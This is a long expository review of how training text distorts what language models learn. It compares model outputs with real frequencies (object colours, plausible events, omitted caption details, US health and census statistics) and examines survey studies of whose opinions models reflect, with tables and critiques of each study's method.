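Small models trained on FineWeb2 outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages tested. Models trained on some corpora that specialists had built for a single language did better still. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2025) draws much of its text from the Internet Archive's crawls, so it can supply pages that Common Crawl missed. *DCAD-2000* (2025) covers 2,282 languages, but classifies only 155 of them as having a high or medium amount of text.

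Speakers of these languages can supply pages and labels that a better filter cannot. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited them to submit addresses of sites in their languages, which should bring in pages that few other pages link to. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) describes a test for language identifiers in 109 languages, built from more than 350,000 lines of real web text that community members labelled. The test should expose errors that tests on clean text miss, but it does not cover most of the languages in FineWeb2.

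Neither effort can collect text that nobody has written. Bole, Jju and Bono, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Ghana, together have more than two million native speakers. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, added support for them only around January 2026, according to Diff's *Language and Internationalization/Newsletters/10* (2026). Many languages are mainly spoken, and their speakers write in another language. A Moroccan who tells a story in Moroccan Arabic may well write to her bank in French or Standard Arabic, so even a complete archive of her writing would give little evidence of how she talks.

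Sign languages have no widely used written form, but some corpora label text as sign language. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 48 of the 417 language codes in JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, were for sign languages. The text under those codes was in other languages, mostly English or Spanish. Those pages probably had videos of sign-language interpreters, and the crawler kept only the surrounding text.

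## Tests of models against known frequencies

A model trained on a distorted corpus does not necessarily learn the distortion. A corpus that mentions murder more often than breathing also contains medical textbooks, from which a model could learn how often people breathe. Researchers test what models have learned by comparing their output with facts known from outside the text, such as census figures or the colour of bananas.

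Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison using three early models. They used American statistics to estimate how often a person breathes, blinks, eats, gets arrested or dies over a lifetime. They then gave each model openings such as "The person is" and recorded the probability of each verb that could follow. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each set of proportions and the real one, which is zero for a perfect match.

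| Source of the proportions | Divergence from real frequencies |
|---|---|
| Word counts from the web | 2.94 |
| RoBERTa | 3.08 |
| BERT | 3.77 |
| GPT-2 | 3.77 |

The models gave better estimates than the counts for some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, and worse ones for others, such as thinking and breathing. They also exaggerated rare events, and overstated dying even more than the word counts did. When BERT filled the blank in "The person ____", it gave "died" 11.4 per cent and "said" 2.4 per cent. Shwartz and Choi suggest this comes from Wikipedia, which has many articles about historical figures who have died. RoBERTa, trained on web pages, overestimated newsworthy events such as being arrested or murdered.

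Shwartz and Choi conclude that the models amplify the bias in their training text. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the word counts came from Google's collection of web phrases, not from the models' training text. If Wikipedia mentions death more often than the web does, BERT could have reproduced its training text faithfully and still looked worse than the counts. Shwartz and Choi also acknowledge that a model's scores do not represent the frequency or probability of events.

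The models' short stories had the same mixture of the ordinary and the sensational. Given the opening "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," the largest GPT-2 wrote about water gushing out of the sink or the man's blood spraying everywhere, depending on the method used to pick its words. Shwartz and Choi also used a test in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The best score on the original test was 61 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Adding sentences about disappointed expectations, like the one about the dropped glass that didn't break, usually lowered the scores. Models of that generation were not very sensitive to the word "not".

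### The colour of bananas

In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, used colour to test whether models pick up this kind of distortion. They paid online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converted the ratings into proportions. They included spinach in every batch to catch careless workers, and rejected any batch in which the worker had not rated it as mostly green.

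They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that could be any colour, such as shirts. In Google Books, a colour word comes directly before the name of a one-colour object 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent for objects with a few colours and 20.3 per cent for those that could be any colour. This fits Grice's maxim, since a reader can guess the colour of a carrot but not of a shirt.

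For one-colour objects, the colour that most often preceded the object's name in Google Books was correct 43.9 per cent of the time. The best small models did no better, even though Paik and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object. RoBERTa scored 42.9 per cent, GPT-2 40.4 and ALBERT 34.3.

The workers' ratings are beliefs rather than measurements, and they seem to understate how uniform some objects are. Lemons, for example, were rated only 73 per cent yellow. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which colour is most common than of its exact share. Photographs support the workers' choice of most common colour. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) found that the top colour in a collection of labelled images matched the workers' top colour for 80 per cent of one-colour objects.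 The top colour in Wikipedia's text matched for only 36 per cent. Wikipedia's top colour for penguins was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

Zhang and colleagues also tested shape, material and size, and found that larger models did no better. But all of their models were small by later standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the colour test on models with up to 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", with or without five completed examples in front. These are the scores for one-colour objects:

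| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

The largest models scored nearly twice as high as the word counts, and these scores may understate their accuracy. Liu and colleagues examined ten mistakes by the largest PaLM model and found only one clear error, a claim that most picnic baskets are red. The others were arguable, such as calling mangoes yellow when the workers had said orange. Memorization probably doesn't explain the high scores, at least for GPT-3, because its training data ended before Paik and colleagues released their ratings.

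As GPT-3 grew, its answers matched the word counts more closely at first, then levelled off. Across all 521 objects, with five examples, the rank correlation with the counts was 0.42 for the smallest version and 0.57 and 0.56 for the two largest. The correlation with people's ratings kept rising, from 0.25 to 0.62. PaLM's correlation with the counts fell slightly with each increase in size.

The wording of the prompt helps explain this improvement. Without examples, davinci gave the typical colour for 56 per cent of all objects when the prompt said "most", 27 per cent when it said "some", 23 per cent with "few" and 14 per cent with "no". A competent reader would respond similarly, since a sentence about the colour of a few bananas is probably not about yellow ones. The model had learned that people use "most" to state what is typical, even if they otherwise write about exceptions.

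Word counts may also understate how informative the text is. They include "yellow banana" but miss "bananas turn yellow as they ripen", which a large model can learn from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their largest models may have memorized longer passages that resemble the prompt. If so, scale would still have helped by letting the models use sentences that state obvious facts.

### Impossible and unlikely events

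Colour tests cover typical properties, whereas Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether models know which events are plausible. They compared the probabilities that five base models, released between 2018 and 2023, assigned to two versions of a sentence. A model succeeded if it gave the more plausible version a higher probability.

In some pairs, one version was mostly impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, it was only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models were right on 93 to 98 per cent of the impossible pairs and 74 to 84 per cent of the unlikely ones. Average human ratings were right on 100 and 95 per cent, respectively.

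The selection formula suggests one reason for the gap. A laptop never buys a teacher, so the corpus contains no true accounts of it, whatever the reporting rate. A boy does occasionally tutor his nanny, and people may write about it because it is unusual. A higher reporting rate can therefore partly offset an unlikely event's rarity, bringing its frequency in text closer to that of the ordinary event.

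This can't be the whole explanation. Models can reject the laptop sentence by learning that people buy things and objects do not, whereas both nannies and boys can tutor. The probability of a sentence depends on how common its words are and how people usually phrase things, as well as on the event it describes. That may be why the models' scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.17 on the unlikely pairs, compared with 0.59 on the impossible ones.

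The gap was smaller for larger models. Among seven models that predict text from left to right, even the smallest did well on impossible events. Accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size, but the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, still scored only 84 per cent on them. Kauf and colleagues left out closed models and models that had been tuned further, so their results don't show how a modern assistant would answer if asked which event was more likely.

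### What captions leave out

Models that process both images and text learn largely from captions. Someone who posts a photograph of a match might write "at the game today!" but is unlikely to count the spectators or say which of them are standing behind the field. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that captions omit positions, numbers, what is absent, and what happened before or after.

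Researchers searched captions for words associated with position, absence, relations in time and number, such as "right of", then read samples to exclude false matches such as "right of way". They estimated that in LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captions from the web, 0.1 per cent of captions describe a position, 0.1 per cent an absence, 0.2 per cent a relation in time and 1.7 per cent a number. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent.

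Kamath and colleagues argue that these ideas are harder to learn from examples than colours are, so even two million captions, or 0.1 per cent of two billion, may be too few. A black shoe and a black horse are much the same colour, but a photograph taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam.

They then gave models an image and asked for the right caption, or for counting, the right number. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

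| Model | Position | Absence | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 11 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 31 | 12 | 43 | 59 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger version | 26 | 13 | 60 | 59 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 62 | 28 | 49 | 75 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88 | 41 | 84 | 81 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 98 | 65 | 88 | 97 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP models score how well a caption fits an image, and their only training text was LAION's captions. They did worse than chance on the test of absence because they tend to ignore the word "not". In that test, three of the four captions wrongly denied something visible, such as calling a red car "not red". A model that ignores "not" will score those captions higher because each mentions something in the picture.

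To test the effect of scale, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, number of captions and length of training. Scores for position and time did not improve with scale, and scores for absence improved only slightly. Counting improved, but if the trend continued, matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

Adding captions translated from other languages did not help overall. It lowered one small model's scores on three of the tests but raised its score for absence from 12 to 16 per cent. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of every language leave these things out, but a drop in one model's scores is weak evidence for that conclusion. Reading a sample of the foreign captions would test the conclusion directly.

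An experiment by Kamath and colleagues gives better evidence that the omissions come from habit. They asked people to describe 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions used for COCO, an older caption collection, 2 per cent of captions mentioned something absent and 2 per cent mentioned a relation in time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, the figures were 52 and 44 per cent. Asking only for positions and numbers mostly increased mentions of those, and relations in time stayed as rare as before.

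This experiment explains why the captions lack the information, but not why the models fail. Other researchers blame the training method, which may reward models for matching a caption to roughly the right picture even when they miss details. Kamath and colleagues ran a small test of their own explanation by training LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent when 39 per cent of the examples involved counting, but only to 50.7 per cent when 7 per cent did. The result supports their explanation, although the gain is small and covers only one of the four skills.

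The closed models complicate the claim about scale. OpenAI's o1 scored almost as high as people on position and time, as did Gemini 1.5 Flash on position. Their developers have not disclosed the training data, so better data, larger models or both could be responsible. Absence was still difficult, and GPT-4o scored 22 per cent on it, worse than guessing. The study shows that adding more captions of the same kind did not fix OpenCLIP. How well current models do is unknown from these results, because the closed models date from 2024 and developers have since replaced them several times.

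### Population statistics

A woman who is always tired might ask a chatbot how likely she is to have diabetes, given that she is 45, does not smoke and has a body mass index of 29. A good answer starts from the share of such women who have it. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test whether models can give such shares accurately.

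Plečko and colleagues made 169 tasks from ten American data sources, which supplied the true figures. The sources were the census bureau's American Community Survey; four surveys of health, medical spending and drug use; a survey of household finances; a survey of social attitudes; and official data on degrees, occupations and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model has to give the distribution of an outcome by one characteristic, such as drug use by age. The other 94 involve a yes-or-no outcome and two to five characteristics at once, such as diabetes by age, education, sex, race and income.

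They obtained a model's estimates in two ways:

- They read the probabilities of the answers. The prompt asks "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" and offers A for yes and B for no. If the model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B 0.03, the estimate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25 per cent. They also swapped the letters and averaged the results, in case a model favoured one letter.
- They asked for the probability. The prompt offers 22 options, which are 0 per cent, 100 per cent and twenty ranges of five points in between. The estimate is the midpoint of the range that the model considers most probable.

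To score a model, they add up the absolute differences between its estimates and the true shares, giving larger groups more weight. Call this total D. The score is

100 × max(0, 1 − D_model / D_baseline).

The baseline gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, a second baseline always predicts the more common answer with certainty, and the formula uses whichever baseline is closer to the truth. A model gets the maximum score if its error is no larger than the survey's sampling error.

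If 20 per cent of every group has some condition, always predicting "no" is off by 20 points. A model that estimates 30 per cent is off by only 10 points and scores 50, while one that estimates 40 per cent is also off by 20 points and scores zero. Rare conditions leave much less room for error. If the true share is 4 per cent, a model that estimates 8 per cent scores zero, even though that might be accurate enough for the tired woman.

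The best averages among the openly available models were low:

| Method | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answers | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probability | 41 | 33 |

Asking the models to state the probability nearly doubled their scores. This fits Wagner and Abend's argument that the probability of an answer need not match the probability of the event, so the scores from stated probabilities are the fairer measure of what the models have learned.

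Two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better than the open models on the 63 tasks they were tested on, all of which involved two or more characteristics. But Plečko and colleagues also calculated the score for a method that gives every group the true national average. For diabetes, this method would give the correct overall rate but show no differences between groups. It scored 46, and they say every model they tested would score close to zero if this were the baseline.

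That comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, because the method starts with a correct average that a model has to supply for itself. A model's estimates of diabetes rates could rise correctly with age and still lose most of their points because they are all too high. The single score does not separate this mistake from getting the trend wrong. The paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that models "do not contain knowledge" of these distributions, since the models did beat the original baselines.

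The models did best on arrests, census data, degrees and occupations. Agencies publish the exact figures for three of these four sources online, so the models may have learned them from tables. Plečko and colleagues found no sign that models had memorized the benchmark's questions, but a model can learn a table without training on questions about it. Most models scored slightly lower on tasks that mentioned sex or race, but the difference was too small for training against prejudice to explain the overall result. Post-trained models did at least as well as their base models.

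Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where the model had scored zero without search. Eight of those tasks were about marijuana. If roughly half of adults have tried marijuana, the 50 per cent baseline is already nearly right, so even a fairly accurate model could score zero.

The most informative test trained models on text without reporting bias. Plečko and colleagues sampled 2,500 people from each of two surveys, in proportion to the population, and had a model write a short story about each person. One story describes Ethan, a 22-year-old bookshop worker who has never used drugs, which people rarely write about. They then trained two small models on the stories. On questions about drug use, the probabilities the models assigned to the answers barely improved. The probabilities they stated improved on 6 of 10 simpler tasks for one model and 3 of 10 for the other, but on none of the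 33 harder tasks. Results for the other survey, on health, were mixed.

Training on a small amount of extra text without the bias was therefore not enough to correct the errors. Selection may still be a cause of the original errors, because 2,500 stories include very few examples of any one group, and the models had already trained on far more ordinary text. The stories also contained no questions or answers about rates. A model may learn to write realistic stories about people like Ethan without being able to estimate how many of them there are.

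The benchmark measures the size of the errors but not their direction. To connect the errors with reporting bias, someone would have to check whether models overestimate the outcomes people like to write about and underestimate the dull ones.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for health, personality and employment statistics, with ranges that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning did not consistently help. The models did well on commonly discussed topics and poorly on specialized health data, as one would expect if accuracy depends on how much people write about a topic.

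The models' stated ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Models did much better in Vivalt's study of economic experiments, where most of their ranges were about right. The two studies used different models and questions, and either difference could explain the contrast. In a preliminary test by Hobor and colleagues, web search slightly improved the weaker models and made the already accurate ones worse.

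### Why scale helps with some questions

Larger models gave much better answers about colours, somewhat better ones about unlikely events and population statistics, and, in the case of OpenCLIP, no better ones about left and right. These results are compatible, because the training text contains different amounts of help for each task:

| What the test asks for | Example | What the training text offers |
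|---|---|---|
| A general truth | What colour are most bananas? | Some sentences that state it |
| The share of cases | How many women of 45 with a given income have diabetes? | Tables for some groups, and stories about selected people |
| A detail of a scene | Is the cup to the left of the plate? | Captions that rarely mention it |

Reporting bias affects sentences about individual bananas more than sentences about bananas in general. A shopper is more likely to mention a banana's color when it is green, but a children's book describing bananas will say that they are yellow. A model that can distinguish these kinds of sentence can correctly give the usual color even if sentences about individual bananas are far more common, and larger models seem to be better at this.

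Few sentences state how common something is in a narrowly defined group. Six age bands, four levels of education, two sexes, five racial groups and five income bands make 1,200 groups, and probably no one has published the rate of diabetes for each. The separate rates for age and income do not determine the rate for older people with low incomes. A larger model can store more tables and combine them more sensibly, but it still has to estimate the rates they leave out.

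Adding more captions of the same kind mostly repeats the same omissions. If hardly anyone writes where the cup is, a model that predicts captions perfectly will hardly ever include the cup's location. The closed models score much higher, which suggests that the limit comes from the captions or the training method and is not inherent to such models.

The colour results are also weak evidence of how large models write other text, such as stories, because Liu and colleagues tested only prompts about what is generally true. "Most bananas are" and "She took a banana out of her bag. It was" require different predictions. In the story, a base model of any size should predict each colour about as often as writers mention it. A large model could therefore always answer that most bananas are yellow and still put too many green ones in its stories.

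## Whose answers models give to surveys

Opinion questions such as "How much do you trust the police?" have no correct answer, but polling organisations record how representative samples of many populations answer them. Researchers put the same questions to language models and measure which population's answers are closest to the models'. Americans write far more than their share of the text in most corpora, so one would expect models to answer more like Americans than like Nigerians or Pakistanis.

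In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out a method that many later studies copied. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. As Plečko and colleagues later did, they labelled the answers with letters and rescaled the model's probabilities for those letters, leaving out the option to refuse, to get a distribution they could compare with people's answers. Some other researchers instead sample many answers and count them.

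To compare two distributions, Santurkar and colleagues number a question's answers from 1 to N in order and calculate the 1-Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least movement along the scale, in steps per answer, that turns one distribution into the other. The alignment score is

1 − W / (N − 1),

averaged over all the questions. It is 1 if the distributions are identical, and 0 if all the answers in one are at the top of the scale and all those in the other are at the bottom.

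Suppose two towns and a model answer the question about the police like this (invented figures, in per cent):

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Alignment with town A | Alignment with town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Town B | 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Random choice | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

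To match town A's answers, 30 per cent of the model's answers must move down one step from "a great deal", 20 per cent a second step, and 10 per cent a third step to "not at all". W is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the alignment is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80.

Choosing answers at random scores higher than the model for both towns, even though the model favours each town's most common answer. Random choice also seems to represent town B better than town A, but only because people in town B are more evenly divided.

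### Opinion groups in the United States

Santurkar and colleagues compared the survey answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans, defined by characteristics such as age, income and religion. Every group's answers were closer to those of the population as a whole than any model's were. Most models differed from the population about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

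These are some of the alignment scores for two OpenAI models:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, and the post-trained model's to those of liberals and people with high incomes. But the base model's scores hardly differ between groups, so calling it "moderate" would overstate a gap of 0.02. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

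The post-trained model's answers also varied far less than people's. It typically gave one option a probability above 99 per cent, as it did for approval of Joe Biden, then the president. Democrats disagree with one another, so a model can give their most common answer to every question and still misrepresent them as a group.

### Countries and cultural distance

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about family, religion, politics and trust. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 353 of its questions with 2,203 from Pew's international polls and put them to a post-trained Anthropic model. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers based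 their measure of similarity on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options.

Even so, the model's answers could be far from American opinion on a particular question. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the surveys, 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

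Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies supply most of the participants in psychology experiments, although their people are unusual by world standards. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues tested whether an OpenAI model, which they call simply GPT, resembles people in these societies. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model to each question in the World Values Survey and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Across 262 measures, the model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

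For each country, Atari and colleagues then calculated how strongly the model's answers correlated with the average human answers. They compared this resemblance with a published measure of the country's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 countries. The correlation was −0.70, so the farther a country was from the United States, the less the model resembled its people. (The abstract attributes this figure to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey.)

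Resemblance also correlated with national income per person (0.85) and with the share of the population that uses the internet (0.69). These correlations cannot identify the cause, because rich countries also tend to be well connected and internet access does not measure how much people write. One might expect internet use to have the higher correlation if access were the main cause, but its lower correlation does not rule that out.

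Atari and colleagues also gave the model two tasks on which cultures differ. In one, people see three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and choose the two that are most closely related. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which people use together. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

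In the other task, the model listed ten ways "an average person" might complete a sentence beginning "I am". Like people in WEIRD societies, it mostly gave personal characteristics rather than family ties and social roles. This comparison is less direct because the human participants described themselves, while the model described an average person.

Other OpenAI models gave similar results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of five GPT models, all of which expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

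In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave the World Values Survey to five models to find out whether models from other developers have the same tilt. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely the model's answers matched those of people there, then compared this ranking with the countries' ranking on each part of the WEIRD label. The table shows the Kendall rank correlations, which would be 1 if the two rankings were identical and about 0 if unrelated.

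| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Industrialized | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All five models lean towards WEIRD countries. BLOOM leans least overall, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its training text in 46 languages. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, design and post-training. Lyman et al. (2025) note in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment* that models with such differences often perform the same task in radically different ways.

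Zhou and colleagues also warn that making models less WEIRD could lead them to give more answers that violate human rights. Three language models judged each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and flagged 15.6 per cent of BLOOM's answers and 11.9 per cent of GPT-4's as violations. But the evidence for a general trade-off is weak. GPT-3.5 and Qwen had almost the same rate (13.9 and 14.0 per cent) despite their different positions in the table, and two of the judges, GPT-4 and BLOOM, were also the models at the two extremes.

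### Naming a country or changing the language

Durmus and colleagues also asked their model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers became more similar to those of people in that country, but sometimes exaggerated national differences. About 31 per cent of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when asked to respond as a Russian. Its explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, although 42 per cent of Russians called such sex acceptable.

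Translating the questions had less effect. When Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in Russian, the answers were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Asking in Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of people in China or Turkey either.

The language of a prompt can still change a model's answers. *Large Language Models Reflect* (2024) found that the same model made different moral assessments of political figures when prompted in different languages. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which models gave more relationship-focused answers in Chinese and more individualistic ones in English. These findings are compatible with those of Durmus and colleagues, because translating a prompt can change a model's answers without making them match the answers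 of people who speak that language.

Tests of newer models separate some of these effects. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions in seven languages, for thirteen countries. The questions for Britain, Kenya and the United States were all in English, so differences between the models' answers for those three countries cannot come from the language of the question.

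*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on ten of the survey's measures for 40 countries. It compared the models' placement of each country with that country's latest survey results, and checked whether the models reproduced the direction and timing of earlier changes. The models were better at placing countries than at reproducing the changes. One possible reason is that a model can apply the same pattern of modernization to every society, and so miss a country whose values changed late or moved back.

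Naming a country in a survey question tests what a model has learned about the people there, while leaving the country out tests which answers the model gives by default. A model could correctly estimate that most people in a country hold some belief but never express that belief unless a user mentions the country.

### Answer order and evenly divided groups

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that much of the apparent resemblance comes from the method. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. About half of the people in the survey are women, but few respondents have given birth in the past year. Each base model's answers were about as evenly spread on the question about giving birth as on the question about sex.

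The models favoured whichever answer was labelled A, especially if they were small. GPT-2 could therefore seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on whether "female" or "male" came first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this by averaging over different orders of the answers. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, regardless of the question or the model's size.

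Post-trained models varied more between questions but did not consistently come closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to the census than to random choice on only 6 of the 25 questions. Post-training did bring models with more than 70 billion parameters closer to the census, so today's larger models might match it better.

A model whose answers are nearly uniform will look more like evenly divided groups, as it did with town B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this in Santurkar and colleagues' data too. In those polls, moderates and people with low incomes gave the most evenly divided answers among the political and income groups, while people over 65 and widowed people gave some of the least evenly divided. The base models may therefore have seemed to resemble moderates because of how moderates answer polls, which would not be evidence about who wrote the corpus.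 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models with countries.

The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. Most text that lists lettered options followed by "Answer:" probably comes from exams and quizzes, where the correct letter varies. If a base model has no other clue to the answer, it should give each letter a similar probability, regardless of what the people surveyed believe.

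Santurkar and colleagues anticipated the problem of order and report that their results held when they rearranged the answers and changed the prompt. This is a good reply to the concern about the letter A, but not to the concern about evenly divided groups, which remain just as divided when the answers are rearranged.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the link between alignment and evenly divided answers in opinion surveys as well. This addresses the possible objection that a census is an unfair test because a model has no household or health insurance to report.

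Tasks without answer options provide a better reply. The list of "I am" sentences in Atari and colleagues' study can't result from a preference for the letter A or from spreading probability evenly over four choices. For the survey results, researchers could rank countries by how closely their answers match random ones, then check whether the model's ranking of countries still follows cultural distance after controlling for that match. Without this check, it is hard to know how much of the −0.70 correlation depends on how divided people are in each country.

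### Answers that match no group

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied little, but that the bias changed randomly from topic to topic. They call this pattern "machine bias" and conclude that models cannot replace people in research on opinions.

If a model's answers resemble Swedes' on religion, Brazilians' on family life and no country's on immigration, some country will still have the highest average score, but calling the model's opinions Swedish or Brazilian would be misleading. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group a model resembled most overall was also its closest match on only 39 to 62 per cent of topics, depending on the model. Text-davinci-003, for example, was closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion.

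A model can have a general lean despite such inconsistencies. If its errors were completely random, they should largely cancel out over the 262 measures in Atari and colleagues' study and leave no strong relation to cultural distance. Atari and colleagues also found that the model they tested was unlike any country on two of the main dimensions on which countries' answers differ, so a model can be closest to the United States without being very close to any country.

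### The same model before and after tuning

A post-trained model's answers may come from the corpus or from the people and rules that shaped its tuning. Durmus and colleagues' model was trained mostly on English text, and North Americans provided most of the human feedback, so a resemblance between its answers and Americans' answers could come from either source.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to separate the effects of pretraining text from those of post-training. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than its base models did. This shift is consistent with OpenAI's report that it used young, college-educated workers for feedback. But AI21's tuned model answered much like its base models, and neither company published enough to establish that its base and tuned models differed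 only in tuning. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled.

The same comparison on political tests gave a less clear result. PsyPost's *Large language models tend to express left-of-center political viewpoints* reports that most chat models leaned left, while their base models gave neutral or incoherent answers. Tuning may have created the lean, or the corpus may already have leaned left and the base models may have handled the questions too poorly for their answers to show it.

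*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared versions of one model from different stages of its training. The first was the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which other developers had post-trained in three stages to make Tulu 3. Ziaei gave each version short descriptions of real respondents from 12 countries and asked it to predict their answers to six questions from the World Values Survey.

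Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers do.

| Stage of training | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example instructions and replies | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred replies | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.83 | 0.45 |

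The base model's predictions varied slightly too much, by about the same amount in WEIRD countries as elsewhere. The first stage of tuning removed about half of the overall variation, and far more of it outside the WEIRD countries than within them. Accuracy rose only from 50.3 to 51.2 per cent. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 per cent.

Random answers alone do not explain the base model's wide spread. The questions had four or ten options, so random choice would have matched at most about a quarter of the respondents, and the base model matched half. However, Ziaei gave the base model a plain-text prompt and the others a chat prompt, which might account for some of the change.

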